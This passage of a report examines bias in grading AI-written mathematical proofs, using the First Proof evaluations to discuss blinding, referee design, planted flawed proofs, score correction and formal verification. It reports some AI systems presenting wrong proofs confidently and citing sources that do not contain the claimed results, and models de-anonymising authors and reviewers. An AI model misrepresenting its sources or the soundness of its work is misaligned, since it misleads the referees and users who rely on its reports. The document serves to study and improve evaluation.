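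The researchers collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies to test whether models can tell which company's model wrote a text. The table shows how often five models named the right company and how often they named the exact model.

| Model that guessed | Company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
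|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Recent versions are especially hard to tell apart. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Blinding may therefore work between two versions of the same model even if it fails between models from different companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also each wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. A grader that favoured Claude's style could therefore favour those models as well.

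None of the texts was a mathematical proof. Proofs have a narrower vocabulary and consist partly of formulas, so they may contain fewer clues. But some of the clues that the models cited would still appear in proofs, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. In the work by Mahdavi and colleagues, a crude rule predicted the grades of proofs partly from the hyphens that OpenAI's models put between sections.

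The study also asked its models to name the author, whereas a grader is asked to mark the proof. A grader that could recognise a competitor's work might not try to while marking, or might recognise it and still mark fairly. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no self-preference in three of the four model families they tested.

These results also do not show what human graders notice. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". Experts may therefore recognise a machine's approach, but Abouzaid already knew where the solutions came from.

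People who guess an author's identity are often wrong. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers of unlabelled poems identified the source correctly only 47.3% of the time. They still rated poems they took to be human 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. Explicit labels made a similar difference (0.81 points). Some readers may have guessed "human" because they liked the poem.

Even if the guesses caused the whole difference, they would barely have affected the comparison between human and AI poems. Readers thought that humans had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems. A bonus of 0.89 points for seeming human would therefore have raised the average for AI poems by only about 0.05 points more than the average for human poems. Blinding can protect a comparison even when graders guess who wrote each work, as long as their guesses are mostly unrelated to who actually wrote it.

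Writing style can also reveal who the graders are. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and it named the reviewer in 55% of cases. On a sample of 2,000, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. A developer who receives detailed comments from a small panel of well-published mathematicians might be able to work out who wrote them. An organiser who promises graders anonymity may have to send developers a summary instead of the original comments.

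### Rewriting proofs and mixing in human ones

An organiser can try to hide who wrote each proof by having one model rewrite them all in one style, as Dekoninck and colleagues did with olympiad solutions. How well this hides an AI system's identity is unknown, but results for human authors are mixed. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the writer less identifiable. For one set of private peer reviews, the share of authors that two models could name fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, which are more like proofs, Opus 5.5's success rate at naming authors fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

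A proof's content may show that a machine wrote it even after the wording has changed. In a sample of texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas were human 99.3% of the time. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* similarly found that, in proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, the earlier results cited in one AI proof were almost twice as similar to those in another AI proof as to those in a human one. This pattern held across models and prompts, so it could show that a machine wrote a proof, but not which machine. Rewriting the sentences wouldn't remove the pattern, because the argument would still depend on the same earlier results.

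Rewriting can also change whether a proof is correct. Suppose a proof shows that a single constant C bounds every function in a sequence, and a model shortens this to "each function in the sequence is bounded". This is weaker because each function could need a different constant. For example, if the nth function always equals n, every function is bounded but no single C works for all of them. If the rest of the argument needs a single C, the rewritten proof has a gap that the original didn't.

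A rewrite can just as easily hide a flaw. Suppose the original established only that each function has its own bound, but the next step requires one bound for all of them. A model rewriting the proof might state that one constant works for every function. This replaces a visible mismatch with an unsupported claim, which a grader could miss. Someone who doesn't grade the proofs should therefore compare the two versions, especially where the rewrite adds a reason or changes a condition.

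A safer option is to standardise only the layout. A script can give every proof the same typeface, heading style and quotation marks without changing any formulas. This removes some of the clues that Desai and colleagues identified and is very unlikely to damage the mathematics. But the wording and structure stay the same, so it offers less protection against a grader who knows a system's style well.

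Graders who also mark exposition need the original text. Tao (2025) points out that the order in which a proof introduces its parts, or a change from the usual notation, can reflect a mathematician's work on the problem. A uniform rewrite could erase both. Graders could mark correctness on the standardised version first, then mark exposition on the original without being able to change the correctness mark.

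Mixing in human proofs prevents graders from assuming that everything they read came from a machine. Some of the human proofs need to be wrong, because if they were all model solutions from textbooks, graders could learn to associate a human style with correctness. The human and AI proofs should also be similar in length and difficulty, because differences could reveal the source. Student contests naturally meet some of these conditions. Dekoninck and colleagues entered an AI system in one such contest, the Miklós Schweitzer competition.

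An organiser can test whether hiding authorship worked by asking graders, after they have submitted their marks, to guess whether each proof came from a human or an AI. With 50 proofs of each kind, someone guessing at random would usually get between 40 and 60 right. A grader who got 80 right could evidently tell the two apart. To find out whether this had affected the grading, the organiser would have to compare the marks given to human and AI proofs of equal quality.

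## How can a whole evaluation be designed to limit grading bias?

Hiding who wrote a proof removes one cause of wrong scores. An organiser who runs the whole evaluation can remove others by controlling who produces the proofs, who grades them, what earns a pass and what the public can inspect afterwards. First Proof is a useful example because its organisers redesigned it twice in 2026 and published most of the record.

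### From a message board to a panel of referees

The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, had no budget and no formal grading. Anyone could try the problems for a week, and mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board. Google DeepMind and OpenAI assessed their own solutions and later changed some of their verdicts. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own trials, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the public's solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work people had done.

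For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues took charge of every stage:

1. Research mathematicians supplied problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each human proof.
2. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Each system had one attempt at each problem, 24 hours in total and no human help.
3. The authors of the problems suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all.
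4. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Only the editors could see which system was which.
5. Two or three referees reported on each solution, during a two-day meeting at Harvard. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgement.
6. The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.
7. They published the solutions, the reports, the verdicts and their reasons.

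The verdicts were the four categories described earlier, from essentially flawless to reject. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, meaning fixes a specialist could make without further review.

When evaluators run the tests themselves, they prevent a developer from submitting the best of several attempts, and they also record failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Readers can see every failure if the ten problems are fixed and the verdicts are published.

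The main constraint is expert time. Thirty referees working for two days provide 60 days of labour. With two or three reports for each of the 39 solutions, they must write 78 to 117 reports, which leaves roughly half to three quarters of a day for each. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, although much of that is presumably waiting. A referee with half a day may miss an error that a slower reader would find, but the published solutions at least let slower readers check.

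### What the referees decided

Three of the four systems were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and have them check each other's work. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The table shows counts of the editors' verdicts.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
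| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because it submitted nothing for Problem 6, where OpenAI's servers returned errors.

Even though every verdict was public, people reported different totals. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives ProofCouncil six solved problems. Scientific American gives it six or seven and ChatGPT four or five, saying that some answers were at the edge of a "somewhat murky" threshold. When First Proof (2026) announced the third batch, it said ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than before, bringing its total to nine, which implies an earlier score of seven.

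The verdicts support counting six problems as passed. The seventh may be Problem 6, since the editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed without the technical fault. That is reasonable, but there is no proof to grade, so counting Problem 6 would inflate the score.

The disagreements between referees that the editors describe did not affect whether an answer passed. On ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions", which both count as a pass. One referee placed ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 between major revisions and rejection, which both count as a fail.

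ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 caused a longer debate. It presented a key claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They agreed that a proof would take substantial work but disagreed on whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected it. A more lenient panel could have credited the system with the referees' own ideas.

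The referees repeatedly complained in their reports that solutions spelled out routine steps and glossed over hard ones, which affects how a panel should read. The UCLA system's answer to Problem 9 explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was generally lucid, but at the crucial step it gave only one vague paragraph and an appeal to standard arguments. Its answer to Problem 4 attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. That paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement the system had to prove.

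A referee who samples a few pages of such a solution will mostly find correct mathematics. A rubric with points for each step could also give it too high a score, unless most of the points are for the hard step. Before the First Proof test, each problem's authors wrote down their proof strategy and the difficulty they expected. Problem 8's authors, for example, predicted that an AI system would have more trouble verifying the construction than finding it. Referees could first check the part expected to be hard, though a valid proof may take another route and have its difficulty elsewhere.

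### Separate scores and negative marks

The four categories mixed different kinds of fault. All the referees agreed that the UCLA system's answer to Problem 7 was too badly written to publish, but its mathematics was correct, so it got "minor revisions". A correct proof with missing citations got the same verdict as a proof with a small mathematical error. The published results marked the difference, but a reader who looked only at the verdicts would miss it.

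For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers had about 30 referees score correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work) separately. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entrants, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run without a harness, and Siege, a set of instructions that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero on it.

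ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four and Siege three. Humanize, which ran on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. But First Proof reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition, and that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations. Under the old categories, many of these faults would have been recorded only as "minor revisions".

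Separate scores may also protect the correctness mark, because a referee annoyed by clumsy prose can take marks off for exposition instead. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and a bad impression of the writing could still lower the other scores, since the same referee gives all three. An organiser could test this by asking some referees to score only correctness and comparing their marks with the correctness marks from referees who give all three scores.

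Negative marks address a different problem, which is that a system with nothing to lose will submit a plausible wrong proof. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system that has a chance p of being right can expect

**p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1**

from submitting, so it should submit only if p is above one half. This also reduces the number of grading errors, because referees can't mistakenly pass a proof that they never receive. If they pass 20% of wrong proofs, withholding five of them prevents one false pass on average.

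Siege submitted answers to only five problems, and three were correct. Headlines reported the number of problems solved, which does not reflect this caution. If Siege had submitted five more wrong proofs, that number would still have been three, or might have been four if the referees had mistakenly accepted one. Negative marks therefore discourage guessing only if developers care about the average score as well as the number solved.

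### Where bias could still get in

The editors of the second batch knew which system had written each solution when they decided, among other things, whether it got two referees or three. They based that choice on how intricate the solution looked. In the earlier examples, where each referee had a 30% chance of accepting a wrong proof, two referees both accepted it 9% of the time and a majority of three accepted it 22% of the time. First Proof had no such voting rule, but the difference is a reason to fix the number of referees in advance or have it chosen by someone who doesn't know which system wrote each solution.

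The editors also explained the line between minor and major revisions to referees who asked about it after seeing the solutions. The published record contains no sign that the editors favoured anyone. In the two split cases where they had to choose between categories, on Problems 1 and 8, they chose the lower one, and both solutions came from the winning system. Still, one person outside the editorial board could hold the list of names until the verdicts are final, which would take almost no extra work.

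Referee anonymity failed at least once. The UCLA system's answer to Problem 2 closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem. The answer cited other papers but not this one, and one referee wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not", which identified the referee as Schwartz. An editor could have kept the referee anonymous by paraphrasing the remark before publication. Schwartz had an obvious reason to be annoyed with the solution, but it still passed because the rules did not allow bad citations alone to push a correct proof below minor revisions.

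All the referees knew they were reading AI proofs, so the animal names could not prevent a general bias for or against machines. The organisers had a human proof of every problem and could have mixed some in with the AI proofs, though a referee suggested by a proof's author might have recognised the argument. Human proofs were limited to eight pages and AI solutions to 12, so length could also have revealed the source of some proofs.

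Funding is another concern. Abouzaid and colleagues asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering, and OpenAI and Anthropic both donated. OpenAI entered the second and third batches, and Anthropic entered the third. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote a problem for the project, compares the situation to drug companies sponsoring researchers or even designing the trials.

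The donations came without conditions, and the organisers could not use them to pay the editors or the foundation's directors. The money went towards creating problems and assessing solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee. Problem authors had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. This prevents them from working for a developer during the test, but they could still hope for a job afterwards. Abouzaid and colleagues describe no such promise for the referees, who had more influence over the scores.

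The results don't appear to favour donors. The academic ProofCouncil beat OpenAI's entry in both batches, and Siege came fourth of five in the third. However, ProofCouncil runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three companies benefit if the best score is high, whoever gets it. Google's charitable arm also helped to fund the third batch.

Disclosing ties is easy, but it conflicts with keeping referees anonymous. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) shows how a contest for proofs handled a similar conflict. Its organisers published the human and automated marks for every submission, along with the tools used to produce it, but shuffled the order so that readers could not match the marks to the public list of entries. First Proof could likewise label each report "tie" or "no tie" without naming the referee, so that readers could compare the two groups' marks for the same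 solutions. This would provide evidence on whether ties affect marks, which no evaluation of AI proofs has so far supplied, though it would not make a lenient referee stricter.

### Rules fixed in advance, and adjudication

An organiser who settles the rubric before seeing any proofs can't tailor it to a favoured system. For *PACE* (2026), which presents an AI system for research mathematics, the researchers wrote a separate 0–7 scheme for each problem from the question and the permitted background, without using the candidate proofs. They used the same scheme for all three submissions and allowed full marks for any valid route.

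A rubric fixed early can still be lenient. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two written policies. For olympiad-style problems, a missing argument is a substantial fault if it is needed and not routine. For First Proof problems, a gap is minor, even if the missing lemma is difficult, as long as the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails.

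ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 failed, but it might well have passed under the looser policy. The referees found the strategy coherent but said that the system had not established its central lemmas. First Proof's editors called for major revisions, which counted as a failure. The organisers could have written either rule months before the test, so a reader of the score needs to know what the rule was as well as when they wrote it.

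Rubrics can't cover every grading dispute. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of AI systems on theoretical physics, has a sensible rule for the rest. When an answer disagrees with the reference solution, the graders check both against the question as published and apply their decision to every model. For example, one question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to its logarithm. The graders accepted either reading from any system that stated its choice and used it consistently. Without such a rule, graders could make a concession to the first system that raises an ambiguity but not to the others.

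Adjudication normally starts with a disagreement, so it misses errors that the graders share. If two referees each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a wrong proof, they disagree on 42% of wrong proofs and both accept 9%. Even an adjudicator who is always right can't catch that 9%, because they never see those proofs. The share is higher if the flaws are hard for everyone to see. An organiser can reduce this share by having the adjudicator also review a random sample of the proofs that both referees accepted.

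### Planting flawed proofs

Such a review finds shared errors only if the adjudicator sees what the referees missed. Planted proofs don't have this weakness, because the organiser already knows whether each one is correct. The organiser breaks one step in a correct proof and mixes the result in with the real submissions. The share of broken proofs that the referees pass is an estimate of their false pass rate. Intact proofs, mixed in the same way, show how often the referees fail correct proofs.

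It is difficult to include enough planted proofs to estimate the false pass rate precisely. If referees pass four of 20, the estimated rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. At the pace of First Proof's second batch, two reports on each of 20 planted proofs would take 20 to 30 days of expert time, increasing the whole panel's work by a third to a half. With automated graders, an organiser can include hundreds of planted proofs.

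The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A changed sign in a textbook proof is much easier to find than an invented theorem with a convincing citation. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 contained a better example to imitate. It cited a result as true everywhere when the source proves it only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of size zero. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. Real AI proofs with known flaws are probably the best material, but once they are public, referees may recognise them and an automated grader may have seen them in training.

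Referees should know beforehand that some of the proofs are planted, since they are giving up their time to read them. The warning may make them more careful than usual, which is good for the evaluation as long as the real submissions are mixed in with the planted ones.

### Correcting a score for known errors

If an organiser knows how often the graders err, arithmetic can remove the average effect. Rearranging the formula for reported scores that Lee and colleagues set out gives

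**share correct = (reported score + rejection rate on incorrect proofs − 1) / (pass rate on correct proofs + rejection rate on incorrect proofs − 1)**

The grader in the earlier 100-proof example reported 50%, passed 95% of correct proofs and rejected 80% of incorrect ones. So

**(0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40**

This recovers the true share of 40%, but it doesn't show which of the 50 accepted proofs are wrong, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use a particular theorem.

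The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The next table holds the 50% score and the 95% pass rate fixed and varies the false pass rate across the interval from 20 planted proofs.

| Assumed false pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 6% | 49% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 44% | 12% |

If 40 of 200 planted proofs passed, the interval for the false pass rate would narrow to about 15–26%, and the corrected score would lie between 35% and 44%.

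A more serious failure occurs when the grader's error rates differ between systems. In the earlier example, the second system's wrong proofs were more persuasive and passed 40% of the time, which gave it a reported score of 62%. Correcting that score with the first system's error rates gives

**(0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.56**

The true share is still 40%. The correction has widened the gap between the systems from 12 points to 16. To fix this, the organiser would need planted proofs in each system's own style.

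Error rates can also vary by subject. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick's marks exceeded the experts' by 0.36 in its most inflated subject, compared with about 0.11 overall. Applying an average correction to a test in that subject would leave much of the inflation in place.

The formula also becomes unstable when a grader can hardly tell good proofs from bad ones. If the grader passes 60% of correct proofs and 50% of incorrect ones, the denominator is 0.10, so each percentage point of noise in the reported score moves the corrected score by ten points. The formula can also give a negative share of correct proofs, for example when the reported score is 15% and the false pass rate is 20%. A negative result means that an error rate is wrong or the sample is too small.

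Even with good error rates, the correction would help First Proof little, because each system attempts only ten problems and one verdict moves its score by ten points. The organisers would do better to spend the referees' time on getting those verdicts right.

### What formal verification leaves to people

If an evaluation accepts only formal proofs, which a computer can check, fluent prose and a grader's opinion of the system's developer can't affect the score. *FrontierMath Erdős* takes this approach with 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were open as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, at a cost of up to $300 per problem. Of the five systems Adamczewski and Bloom ran, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none.

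People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the right one. Erdős conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers have an infinite sum, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 1/2, 1/3 and every later reciprocal become 0. If a translator wrote the reciprocals this way, no set would have an infinite sum. The conjecture would then hold because its condition could never be met, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof. Such mistakes can survive human review, as with the 11 *Annals* papers mentioned at the start.

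This becomes more urgent when there are hundreds of proofs to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, of which 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

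The public website Left to Solve invites people to set AI agents to work on more than 45,000 open problems. Richard DeMillo, a sceptic about machine-checked proof, reports in Number 10's post *SP-03* (2026) that thousands of the submissions accepted by the site's software need further adjudication. He also reports that many address the wrong question, but doesn't say how many.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. The statement may be a few lines long, and an organiser can have several experts review it before any system runs, so that every entrant faces the same one. This safeguard is weaker when the developer supplies the statement, because the developer has a stake in the result and is then defining the problem.

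Some research questions don't fit the format at all. First Proof's Problem 9 asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a description of what they count. Three of the four systems found correct formulas, all different, and the referees thought some of them were contrived. Lean can check that a formula gives the right numbers, but referees have to judge whether a contrived description still counts as an interpretation.
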